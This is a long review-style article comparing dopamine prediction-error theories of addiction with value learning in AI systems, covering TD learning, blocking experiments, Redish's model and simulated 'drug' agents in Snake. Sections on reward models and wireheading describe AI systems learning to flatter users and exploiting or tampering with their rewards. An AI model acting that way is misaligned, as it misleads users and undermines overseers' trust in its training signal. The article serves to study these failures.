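# Addiction, psychosis and other disorders of prediction-error learning as models for runaway value learning in AI

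## Prediction errors and learned value in brains and machines

Prediction-error learning is learning from the difference between the expected outcome and the actual one. Experimental psychologists worked out its rules in animals, mostly from the 1960s on. Computer scientists turned those rules into algorithms in the 1980s, and in the 1990s neuroscientists found that certain midbrain cells fire much like the error signal in those algorithms. Later versions of the algorithms now train game-playing programs, robots and, in altered form, language models.

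Computational psychiatry also draws on this work, treating mental disorders as faults in particular computations, often those involving prediction errors. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) mentions two well-known proposals: addiction as an unbounded error signal, and schizophrenia as misplaced errors that create spurious associations. Both are contested. Even so, if a biased error signal can lead a person to pursue something far beyond its worth, an artificial system that learns from a similar signal might go wrong in a similar way, and the psychiatric literature might help engineers recognise the problem. How far the comparison holds depends on what the signal is and what it changes, so this section explains the arithmetic first.

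### The update rule

The value of a situation, written V, is the total future reward that a learner expects from it. Later rewards usually count for less, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: V is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A learner could wait until all the rewards had come in and then correct its estimate, but it would have to remember everything that happened on the way. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, avoids the wait. If the estimates are right, the value of the present moment equals the reward that comes now plus the discounted value of the next moment. Any difference between the two sides is the prediction error, δ:

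δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The learner then moves its estimate a small step in the direction of the error:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The learning rate α is a fraction, say 0.2. Suppose a light always precedes a drop of juice worth 1, and nothing of value follows the juice. The light starts with a value of 0.

| Pairing | V before the juice | δ at the juice | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
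| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.893 |
| 20 | 0.986 | 0.014 | 0.988 |

The error shrinks by a fifth at each pairing, and V levels off near 1. If the experimenter withholds the juice once V reaches 0.988, δ is 0 − 0.988, and V drops to about 0.79. If juice follows only half of the lights, V hovers around 0.5, and the errors of about +0.5 and −0.5 cancel on average.

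Because δ includes the value of the next moment, a cue that has gained value can give value to an earlier cue. If a bell rings a second before the light, and the light is already worth 1, the light's appearance gives δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 (with γ at 1) before any juice comes, so the bell starts to gain value. With training, the prediction error moves back to the earliest reliable sign of reward.

*Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) explains that prediction-error learning stops once the value function correctly predicts the reward, because the learned value then cancels the reward in the prediction error, δ. In its model of addiction, the drug adds a term to δ that no value can cancel, so learning does not stop.

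### Blocking

Because learning stops once an outcome is fully predicted, an animal that has learned all it can about one cue learns little or nothing about a second cue added alongside it, however often the second cue is paired with the same outcome. The psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated this effect, called blocking, in rats in the late 1960s. It ruled out the older idea that pairing a cue and an outcome closely in time is enough for learning.

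Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner supplied the standard explanation in 1972. All the cues present at one time contribute to a single prediction, so they share a single error. If the light has a value of 1 and the new tone 0, together they predict 1. The food is worth 1, so δ = 0 and the tone gains no value. Doubling the food raises δ to 1, and the tone then gains value ("unblocking"). The shared error can also lower the value of cues. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes the over-expectation procedure, in which two cues that each predict one food pellet appear together. The animal expects two pellets and gets one, so δ is −1 and both cues lose value, even though food has followed them every time.

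Blocking is less reliable than textbooks suggest. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 failures to replicate it. The psychologist Fabian Soto replied that, under existing theory, the effect depends on whether the two cues belong to the same sense. In response, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* (Maes, Krypotos and colleagues, 2018) maintained that the limits of the effect are poorly understood. Researchers also disagree about whether a blocked animal fails to learn about the second cue. On the rival "comparator" account, the animal learns about it but does not act on it because the first cue is much stronger. Nasser and colleagues call the evidence for this account contradictory. A test that relies on blocking, in animals or machines, therefore needs a control condition in which blocking demonstrably occurs.

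### Dopamine as the carrier of δ

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that cells in the midbrain release into the striatum, a region involved in motivation and action, and into much of the frontal cortex. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) proposed that its brief ("phasic") bursts and dips carry δ. The evidence came from recordings of single cells in monkeys. In one task, a light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and juice followed. Early in training, most of the dopamine cells fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light, although nothing in between marked the time. These responses match the table above, with a positive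 error at first, then zero error as the burst moves to the cue, and a negative error when the reward is omitted. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the cells behaved this way. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, Schultz's 2013 review, reports that the size of the responses also followed the TD error closely in a later task with several steps.

Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, used a blocking experiment to test whether dopamine responses reflected prediction-error learning or simple pairing of cue and juice. They taught monkeys that picture A meant juice and picture B meant none. Then they added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y were therefore paired with juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only after B and Y. When each picture later appeared alone, the monkeys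 licked in anticipation for a median of 0 milliseconds after X and 323 after Y, though eye tracking showed that they had looked at both. Of 85 dopamine cells, 39 responded to Y but not X, and none responded to X but not Y. Early in training with the pairs, before the learning had happened, 19 of 38 cells fired at the juice that followed B and Y, compared with 9 of 38 at the juice that followed A and X.

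Such recordings show only correlation. Nasser and colleagues review two experiments that tested causation with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified cells on or off. Steinberg and colleagues put rats through a blocking procedure and switched their dopamine cells on when the fully predicted food arrived. The rats then learned about the cue that should have stayed blocked. Chang and colleagues briefly switched the cells off while rats received exactly the food they expected, and the cues lost some of their power, as if the food had been less than expected. In both experiments, the artificial signal affected learning as a real prediction error would. Redish pointed out, however, that the natural dip after a missing reward is far smaller than the burst after an unexpected one, so simple TD models explain poorly how animals unlearn.

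### Rival accounts

Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also think the field is probably moving toward a new framework that either greatly improves TD learning or abandons it. Costa has a stake in this view, having co-authored some of the results that don't fit TD learning. Dopamine cells that project to different regions behave differently, and many show nothing like δ. The fit is best in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. Some anomalies can be explained by changing the model. For example, dopamine ramps up as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, which is inconsistent with the basic model, but a model in which value rises ever more steeply near the goal produces the ramp.

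Dopamine responses to errors in predicting neutral events are harder to explain as errors about value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, exposed rats to neutral cues in fixed pairs, A before B and C before D, with no reward. Dopamine responses to all four cues faded with repetition, but those to B and D, which the rats could predict, faded faster and further. In five further rats, the experimenters then reversed the order within each pair. The responses to B and D, which were now unpredicted, returned at once, which waning novelty cannot explain. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports earlier optogenetic experiments that also suggest a role beyond value. When researchers activated dopamine cells during learning, the preceding cues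 did not gain value and instead became linked to the particular events that followed. On this reading, dopamine still signals prediction errors, but value is only one of several things those errors can be about.

A more radical rival theory drops the reward prediction error. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that when a reward arrives, the animal looks back for cues that preceded it more often than expected by chance, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The team ran eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. In the simplest, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response to the sugar rose in every mouse, whereas under TD learning it should start high and decline a little as the setting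 itself comes to predict reward. In another test, a learned cue stopped being followed by reward. The dopamine response to the cue persisted after the mice stopped licking, whereas in simple TD learning the cue's value falls to zero.

TD learning can explain part of this. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained mice on an odour that water followed 75 per cent of the time, and then gave some of them extra water between trials. Licking and the dopamine response to the odour both declined when the extra water came without warning, but when a second odour signalled it, licking stayed about the same and the dopamine response declined less. The backward association between odour and water is equally strong in the two groups, so the retrospective model cannot easily explain the difference. A TD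 model can if it assigns a value to the wait between trials. Unsignalled water raises that value, so the increase in value when the odour arrives is smaller.

Two studies from the laboratory that developed the retrospective model reopened the debate. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) found that mice relearned a cue within a few trials after ordinary extinction, in which the cue comes without the reward. When rewards continued without the cue during extinction, relearning was as slow as the original learning, and 40 per cent of the mice never relearned the cue. Suppressing dopamine at those rewards prevented the erasure. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) showed that mice learned a cue in about 9 trials when trials were ten minutes apart and in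 about 94 when they were one minute apart, so both groups needed about the same total time. The update rule V ← V + αδ can fit this result, since α can take any value, but does not predict it. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) argues that the dopamine burst at a cue also helps to produce the response itself.

The dispute matters more for the psychiatric side of the comparison than for the artificial one. A TD program computes δ in a line of code, and a researcher can print it at every step, but in a brain researchers have to infer it from firing rates and fluorescence. A theory of addiction or psychosis that depends on dopamine being δ is therefore no better supported than that inference.

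### Where learned value sits in AI

The closest counterpart of V in an artificial system is a value network, or critic, which takes a situation as input and outputs a single number. TD errors train it, as they trained early master-level programs for backgammon and chess. Many agents learn a Q-function, which gives a separate value for each available action, and choose the action with the highest value. In Q-learning the error is δ = r + γ max Q(next, a′) − Q(now, a), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available at the next step. In actor-critic systems, the critic estimates value and the actor selects actions, and the critic's errors adjust both.

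Training language models on human preferences involves another kind of learned value. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(s₁−s₂)), where s₁ and s₂ are the answers' scores. If the first leads by 2 points, the predicted probability is 0.88, and if the rater chooses it, the remaining error of 0.12 pushes the scores slightly further apart. Developers then normally freeze the reward model and use it to supply r. A frozen reward model that overrates flattery is like a distorted sense of taste, because the reward itself is wrong and a critic that learns from it will accurately predict that wrong reward.

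The language model itself is trained mostly on advantages. An advantage is the difference between an output's score and a baseline, which is the expected score. The baseline can come from a critic. A popular alternative, group relative policy optimisation, uses the mean score of several answers to the same question and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the two correct ones score 1 while the others score 0. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the wording of the two correct answers more probable and that of the other six less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

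The mean plays the role of V in TD learning. When all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the problem. But training computes a new mean from each batch of answers and doesn't store it, so no expectation can build up from week to week. Some distortions of the reward also cancel. A bonus given to all eight answers raises the mean by the same amount, so the advantages stay the same. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change them either, because of the division by the standard deviation. But a bonus for one feature, such as a compliment to the user, does not cancel until all eight answers contain the compliment, and by then the model compliments the user nearly every time.

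Such training adjusts the policy weights, the parameters that determine how probable each output is, so that the model is disposed toward certain outputs. These weights need not represent how good an answer is, although researchers have looked for value and error signals inside language models and found some candidates. A language model's first training, in which it learns to predict the next word, also uses prediction errors, but these measure how far its predictions were from the actual text and involve no reward.

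None of this learning takes place while someone chats with a deployed model whose weights are fixed. The conversation adds to the network's input, which can change its output considerably, but the system computes no δ or advantage and makes no weight updates, so the next user starts from the same weights. Learning resumes only if the developer later trains on the logs. Runaway value learning therefore does not explain why a chatbot grows more extravagant over a long conversation.

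### Three meanings of "runaway", and a standard for comparison

"Runaway" has at least three meanings in this literature, each with a different cause. The first is unbounded growth, in which the learned value V rises with each repetition and never settles because of a non-compensable error, one that stays positive however high V becomes. The second is bounded overvaluation, in which learning stops normally but at too high a value. For example, if a fault adds 0.5 to every reward of 1, V climbs to 1.5, where the prediction error δ reaches zero and learning stops. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit, and he showed that his model behaves similarly when dopamine loses effectiveness with each dose and all values stay finite. Behaviour alone may not distinguish the two, since an animal can choose a drug every time in either case.

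The remaining meaning is spread, where value or pursuit appears in settings that were never rewarded. This can happen even when value is not high. Some spread is normal, so it counts as a disorder or defect only when it goes further than a healthy learner would generalise. Among the cells that Waelti and colleagues recorded, 16 responded to the blocked picture X, and 13 of these had also responded to picture B before B was ever paired with juice, probably because B resembled the rewarded picture.

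Superficial similarities between a patient and a program are easy to find, so a claim that an AI mechanism is the counterpart of a psychiatric one has to meet stricter conditions. In both, the signal must be an error about value that changes later value or behaviour, rather than, say, a fixed score or a turn of phrase. The error must also be biased in the same way. An error that cannot reach zero does not match an error with too much random noise, even if both lead to excessive pursuit. The two must also develop similarly over time. A disorder that builds up over hundreds of rewarded repetitions has no counterpart in a program that behaves strangely from its first step.

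The fourth condition is that people and machines respond in the same way to corresponding interventions. This is usually the hardest condition to check in people and the easiest in machines. Steinberg's unblocking experiment is a model for the test, since it changed the signal at one moment, left everything else alone, and measured whether learning followed. If removing the bias from δ corrects the program's behavior but the corresponding treatment doesn't help patients, the two share at most part of their mechanism. A case can also meet only some of the conditions. An agent that has the right signal and the right bias but recovers as soon as the reward changes shares a component of addiction but not its persistence. A language model that writes about craving while no learning is under way meets none of the four conditions.

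## Addiction as an error signal that learning cannot cancel

Most addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically. Cocaine blocks its reuptake, so more of it stays outside the cells. Amphetamine makes cells release more, and nicotine and heroin raise it indirectly. A dose therefore raises dopamine even when the user fully expects it. If dopamine carries the prediction error δ, every dose should register as better than expected, no matter how many the user has taken. The neuroscientist David Redish formalized this idea in a TD model in 2004, and it became the standard example of a non-compensable error. Later experiments confirmed that the dopamine surge persists in trained animals, but they have mostly not found the endless rise in value that the model predicts.

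### The equation

When an animal moves from one state to the next and receives a reward R there, the ordinary error in Redish's model is

δ = γ^d[R + V(next)] − V(current)

where d is the time the animal spends in the current state, so a longer wait discounts the outcome more heavily. For a drug, the model adds a dopamine surge, D, and puts a floor under the result:

δ = max(γ^d[R + V(next)] − V(current) + D, D)

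The max operator returns the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, the ordinary error plus D or D alone, so δ after a dose can never be less than D.

In Redish's choice simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of R = 1 and a surge of D = 0.025. Suppose there is no discounting, nothing of value follows the drug, and the learning rate is 0.1. The table compares Redish's model with a simpler one that adds D to the reward, so that δ = R + D − V.

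| Dose | δ with the floor | V with the floor | V without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.025 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.397 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 36 | 0.026 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 1.162 | 1.025 |
| 500 | 0.025 | 2.162 | 1.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 3.412 | 1.025 |

The two models behave identically until V passes 1 at the 36th dose. After that, the floor keeps δ at 0.025, so V rises by 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 with each dose and never levels off. Without the floor, V settles at 1.025, only 2.5 per cent above the drug's ordinary reward.

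The surge alone, then, does not produce runaway growth. The expression max(x + D, D) is the same as max(x, 0) + D, which makes the role of the floor clearer. Once V exceeds 1, the drug's ordinary reward is smaller than the animal expects, and R − V is negative. In the simpler model this disappointment grows until it cancels D. In Redish's model it counts as zero, so a dose can never disappoint. (The floor has to apply to drugs only. With D = 0, the formula as written would abolish disappointment over natural rewards too, although Redish says that it reduces to ordinary TD learning.)

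In AI, a reward model that overrates flattery resembles the simpler version and leads only to bounded overvaluation. A counterpart of Redish's mechanism needs a prediction error that stays positive after the value has overshot. Anyone who gives an artificial agent a simulated drug has to check which of the two they have built.

Redish himself doubted that the drug's value would grow without limit, because the brain's compensating mechanisms probably cap cocaine's effects. He therefore multiplied every R and every D, for natural rewards as well as drugs, by 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of doses so far. With the numbers used above, the drug's value then levels off at about 1.0. A natural reward of 1 has no floor to hold up its value, so it is worth only 0.37 after 100 doses and less than 0.01 after 500. The agent still ends up preferring the drug, but because natural rewards have lost almost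 all their value.

### Simulated choices and predictions

The simulated agent chose between the drug and an alternative reward with probabilities proportional to their learned values. Early on, nearly all of the drug's value comes from R, and the contribution of D builds up slowly. The agent can therefore move from casual to compulsive use without any change in the drug's effect on dopamine. Faced with the same alternative, the agent was more likely to take the drug between its 750th and 1,000th actions than between its 250th and 500th. A larger alternative reward made it less likely to take the drug at both stages. Redish thought this might explain why vouchers help some people stop using cocaine but don't always work. By his account, they should help most early in the transition to addiction, before the drug's value has grown.

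Other simulations put a price on each reward. The agent chose a reward less often as its price rose, with a slope of −1.5 for natural rewards and −0.8 for the drug. At a price of 0.5, those slopes imply that the agent gives up about 75 per cent of its natural rewards but only 40 per cent of its doses. Because the drug's value keeps rising while its price stays constant, the agent should become less sensitive to price as it uses more of the drug. By contrast, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of "rational addiction", in which users maximise their well-being over time, predicts much the same price sensitivity for drugs as for other goods, according to Redish.

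The model also predicts that the dopamine response to a drug should appear at the cue, as it does with a natural reward, but also persist when the drug arrives. And since δ never reaches zero, a second cue should keep gaining value even when an older cue already predicts the drug, so blocking should not occur with drugs.

The model predicts no blocking only if the surge, D, is large compared with the drug's ordinary reward. If the surge is small, the model predicts strong blocking, though the second cue still slowly gains value. With D at 0.025, a second cue introduced after full training gains only 0.0025 at each pairing, or 0.15 over 60 pairings, while a cue that animals learn about from scratch would reach about 1.06 in the same time. An experiment of ordinary length could easily miss such a slow gain.

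### Blocking with cocaine and nicotine

Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler carried out the first test in 2007, with rats that gave themselves cocaine. They measured what the rats had learned about a cue by testing whether it could revive their drug-seeking. The rats showed blocking, meaning that a second cue, added after the first already predicted cocaine, gained little power to revive drug-seeking. If cocaine always produced a large positive error, the second cue should have worked almost as well as any other.

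Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, objected that cocaine was a poor choice of drug. Cocaine keeps dopamine outside the cells for longer, but it also makes dopamine cells fire less, and brief bursts of that firing should carry δ. Nicotine increases the bursts. The team therefore ran a blocking experiment on 134 rats, using food as the reward for some and intravenous nicotine for others. In ten daily sessions, the rats in the blocking groups learned that a first cue predicted the reward, while the control rats received the same cue and reward unpaired. For four more days, a second cue accompanied the reward in every group. The rats could then press either a lever that only turned on a cue or an inactive lever. If they had learned nothing about the cue, they should press the two levers about equally often.

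With food, the second cue drew 69 per cent of presses in the control rats and 59 per cent in the blocking group, as expected if blocking occurred. With nicotine, the figures were 55 and 57 per cent. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that nicotine resists blocking, but neither nicotine figure differed reliably from 50 per cent. The control rats had barely learned about the second cue, so there was little for blocking to prevent.

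The more interesting result comes from the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue, the top quarter of the blocking group. The second cue drew 74 per cent of their presses, against 50 per cent in the bottom quarter. Among the food-trained rats, the top and bottom quarters barely differed (65 and 66 per cent). Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, counts this as support because most rats showed normal blocking with nicotine and the high responders didn't, "exactly as predicted". This is weak support. Seven rats are very few, and each rat had the same active lever in both tests, so a rat that simply favoured one side would score high for both cues. The lack of that pattern with food counts somewhat against this explanation, but the result still needs a larger replication in which the control rats clearly learn.

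Another experiment, by Katherine Marks and colleagues in 2010, tested the floor directly. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. According to Redish's model, the remaining lever should still gain value, because even a small dose gives a positive error. If a smaller dose than expected can give a negative error, the lever should lose value. The results did not fit the model, as Redish acknowledged in 2021. He suggested that most laboratory rats may keep the drug in their bodies at a preferred level, and that addiction is a different condition that only a minority develop.

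Rats also often turn down cocaine. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, a 2007 study from Serge Ahmed's laboratory, they preferred water sweetened with saccharin, although a review of earlier data showed that intravenous cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum much more than sweet drinks do. This preference shows that a large dopamine surge is not enough to make a drug irresistible. It does not by itself refute the model, because a large enough alternative can outweigh the drug at any stage. However, rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin, even though they choose saccharin when offered both. Redish suspects that the two tests engage different decision systems, which value cocaine differently.

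### Recording dopamine at drug cues

None of these experiments measured the theory's central quantity. If each dose adds to the value of the cues that precede it, dopamine cells' response to drug cues should keep growing and should exceed their response to food cues. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* by recording how individual cells responded to both kinds of cue.

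In the first experiment, one tone preceded a drop of sucrose solution, another sounded as an infusion of remifentanil (a very short-acting opioid) began, and a third had no consequence. In 21 dopamine cells from rats that had received the drug, firing did not differ significantly between the sucrose and opioid cues, and both cues produced more firing than the neutral tone. Rats later worked harder for the same dose of remifentanil than for sucrose, so the drug was not a weak reward. The drug-exposed rats' dopamine cells were more active overall than those of rats that had never received opioids. They fired more at rest and responded more to the sucrose cue, the sucrose itself and even the neutral tone.

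The second experiment, at another institution, made the two rewards easier to compare. One sound signaled water, and the other signaled the same water plus remifentanil, or plus saline for the control rats. The experimenters recorded the dopamine cells in sessions without the drug, so the drug itself could not affect their firing. The rats with opioid experience went to the correct port faster after the drug sound than after the water sound, so the drug sound clearly motivated them more. Their dopamine cells also responded slightly more to the drug sound, but so did those of the control rats, for which neither sound had ever signaled a drug. That small difference therefore probably came from the sounds or the procedure. The difference between the groups was again larger, and the cells of the drug-exposed rats responded more strongly to both sounds. One rat took the drug but developed no special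 reaction to the drug sound, and its dopamine cells behaved like those of the control rats.

Lehmann and colleagues propose that opioids amplify dopamine responses in the place where the animal takes the drug, and that other brain systems direct the extra motivation towards the drug. This partly resembles incentive sensitisation, the theory that drugs make the brain's "wanting" system over-reactive. It also implies a different kind of runaway, which spreads to other cues instead of growing at one. The evidence is limited because nearly all the rats were male and each sound had the same meaning for every rat. Electrodes in the midbrain also cannot measure how much dopamine the cells release in the striatum, where local circuits can alter the amount.

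Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, measured that release with a fluorescent sensor in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The mice learned that one cue announced a drop of fat solution and another announced brief stimulation of their own dopamine cells, which they triggered with a lever. Stimulation tests the theory more cleanly than any drug because it produces the dopamine surge without a drug's other effects. The results supported the first half of the theory well. As the mice learned, dopamine responses appeared at both cues. The response to the fat itself disappeared, but the response to the stimulation persisted, which left Redish's double signal, with one response at the cue and another at the stimulation.

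A test of the second half gave 29 mice at least 500 further trials with the stimulation over a month. Under Redish's numbers, 500 doses would add 1.25 to the cue's value, more than doubling it. The mice's dopamine response to the cue did not grow, and their preferences did not shift towards the stimulation. Those that had started without a preference moved slightly towards the fat. Lengthening the stimulation from 2 bursts to 30 raised the cue response and changed many preferences, so the system could still learn. The cue response seems to follow the size of the surge and then level off.

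Neither version of the equation fully explains this result. Redish's floor explains why dopamine persists at the stimulation but wrongly predicts endless growth. The simpler version explains the plateau, but only by assuming that learning has cancelled the surge, and the sensor showed that it had not. Something between the dopamine and the learned value must limit the effect. A slow loss of value would be enough, because at V = 1, forgetting 0.25% per dose would offset a gain of 0.0025. Lehmann and colleagues suggest another possibility, the retrospective theory of dopamine, in which a cue's importance can stabilise without the dopamine response falling to zero. Both ideas are consistent with the earlier finding that stimulating dopamine cells at an expected reward makes rats learn about a blocked cue, because an artificial error can start learning without making it continue for ever. Keiflin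 and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, note that the same stimulation between trials had no such effect, so its timing mattered.

### What survives of the model

The double signal is the best-supported prediction. Paul Phillips and colleagues had already found it in 2003 with fast-scan voltammetry, which measures dopamine chemically from moment to moment. In rats trained with cocaine, both the cue and the drug raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. But Brandon Aragona and colleagues later found the response to the cue in the core of the accumbens and the response to the drug in its outer shell. If the two signals reach different cells, the surge from the drug may not train the cue's value. The evidence in humans is more mixed, according to *Disordered gambling*, a 2014 review.

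The model may also still describe a minority of individuals. In a 2021 chapter, Redish calls the evidence that some individuals develop runaway valuations "overwhelming", citing rats that choose cocaine over a sweet alternative or endure shocks to get it. These rats clearly pursue the drug more persistently than most, but that doesn't show that their learned values are still rising. In mice studied by Pascoli and colleagues, persistence seemed to come instead from a failure to revise a value downwards. When the long stimulation began to carry a risk of a mild foot-shock, 18 of 27 mice switched to the fat solution, and their dopamine response to the stimulation cue fell relative to their response to the fat cue. The other nine kept choosing the stimulation, and the difference between their responses to the two cues stayed high. The stimulation produced similar dopamine surges in both groups,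 and the mice were almost genetically identical, so neither the strength of the signal nor inherited differences can easily explain which mice persisted.

That is closer to Redish's second theory of addiction than to his first. *A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) treats decision-making as the work of several interacting systems, each of which can fail in its own ways. An excessive dopamine signal is only one vulnerability. Someone may also shift too quickly from planning to habit, and keep taking a drug despite knowing better. A teenager may plan well but from the false belief that smoking is attractive, and a person who heavily discounts the future may accept later harm for pleasure today. In another failure, which Redish and colleagues had modelled in 2007, the agent learns from its wins but dismisses its losses by deciding that the situation was different.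 This extends the account to gambling, where no drug causes a dopamine surge.

On this view, addiction is a symptom with several possible causes, so two people with the same habit may need different treatment. The framework is so broad that it can accommodate almost any case unless researchers can tell the failures apart beforehand. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), a reply to commentators, Redish and his co-authors accepted that further work would have to show whether their classification helped to identify and treat particular groups. In 2021, Redish still thought that finding the failure in a given patient would require specially designed tests.

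Other researchers kept a single mechanism but changed the equations. In 2009, Amir Dezfouli and colleagues added a homeostatic set point to Redish's model. In 2010, Payam Piray and colleagues proposed that drugs disrupt planning while speeding up habit learning. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues (2017) combined learning with the older idea that animals try to keep a steady level of drug in the body. That idea explains why rats wait longer between infusions when each one contains more cocaine, which is hard to explain by reward learning alone.

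A steady drug level cannot fully explain addiction either. In *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, Manu (2025) points to the "incubation" of craving, in which rats seek a drug more strongly after weeks without it. Without doses there are no drug-induced errors, so nothing in Redish's model would raise the drug's value. Manu also cites mice that lack dopamine but still learn to prefer cocaine, and rats that choose another rat's company over heroin or methamphetamine, even after long use.

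Treatment results give no stronger support to a dopamine-only theory. Regier (2026), in *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction*, reports that drugs which stimulate or block dopamine receptors looked promising in animals but were largely unsuccessful in human trials and sometimes made patients worse. These drugs change dopamine signalling for hours, during ordinary rewards as well as drug use, so their failure is weak evidence about what would happen if a doctor could remove only the surge after a dose. Rewarding abstinence has worked better, even though it leaves the drug's effect on dopamine unchanged. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (2015) attributes its success partly to the concrete alternative it offers, which makes patients stop and compare the drug with something else.

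## Artificial agents given a drug or a relief button

An artificial agent that seeks a "drug" instead of its goal can look addicted for either of two reasons. The reward may be flawed, giving more for the drug than for the task, so that even an agent that learns perfectly will take the drug. Or the reward may be sound and the agent may fail to learn from it correctly. Redish's model of addiction is an example of the second, because the drug's dopamine surge keeps pushing the learned value above the reward that the drug brings. A researcher can tell the two apart by working out which behaviour would earn the most reward. The reward is at fault if that behaviour neglects the task, and the learning is at fault if that behaviour includes the task but the agent neglects it anyway.

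Three experiments between 2018 and 2026 gave agents something like a drug. Two of them cite Redish as the basis for doing so, but none includes a non-compensable error, meaning a prediction error that learning cannot cancel.

### A drug in the game of Snake

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018), the earliest of the three, proposed treating wireheading as a kind of psychological disorder. The researchers used the game Snake, in which the player steers a constantly moving snake towards seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gives k times the reward of a seed but makes the snake u cells longer. A long snake is hard to steer, so taking the drug for its immediate reward makes the rest of the game harder.

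They then derived conditions under which an agent should become addicted. Suppose the snake can eat either a seed, worth 20, or a drug, worth 20k. On an 8 × 8 board with a snake that starts four cells long, at most 60 more seeds can fit. In the worst case for the drug, eating it leaves the snake with no future reward at all, while eating the seed leads to a perfect game. The drug still has the higher Q-value if

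20k > 20 + γ(60 × 20), which is the same as (k − 1)/γ > 60.

With the discount factor γ at 0.9, k must exceed 55. A second condition, k/u < 1, ensures the drug gives less reward per cell of growth than a seed, so a board filled with drugs would score less than one filled with seeds.

The first condition describes a drug worth more than 55 seeds, in a game with room for 60, and an agent whose values are accurate. If the drug's Q-value is higher and correct, taking the drug is the best choice under the discounted reward, even if it looks bad to someone who wanted a long game.

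Q-learning agents played three versions of the game. The drug had no effect in the first, gave 1.5 times a seed's reward and four cells of growth in the second, and gave six times a seed's reward and eight cells of growth in the third. Behzadan and colleagues say that the third version meets both conditions, but (6 − 1)/0.9 is about 5.6, far below 60. Their condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so addiction could still have appeared, but the experiment did not test the derivation.

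Agents with the inert drug scored highest. The other two groups levelled off at lower scores and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not statistically significant. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that these agents may have settled on a mediocre policy that more exploration would improve. The scores support that reading. Average returns in training stayed at about 200 or less in every version, even though two drugs would have earned 240 in the version where each was worth 120. An agent addicted to that drug should have outscored the agents with the inert drug, but it scored lower. The comparison is also uneven, because only the active drugs lengthened the snake and made the game harder.

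The paper describes Redish's theory accurately, but its program omits the theory's central element. The agents learned by the ordinary Q-learning rule, and the drug was only a larger reward r, which the Q-value can come to match. The snake's behavior is also not wireheading in the narrow sense. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes agents that exploit a badly chosen reward from agents that interfere with how the reward is measured. The snake eats an item on the board, and the scoring works as its designers intended.

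### Seven disorders, one reward term each

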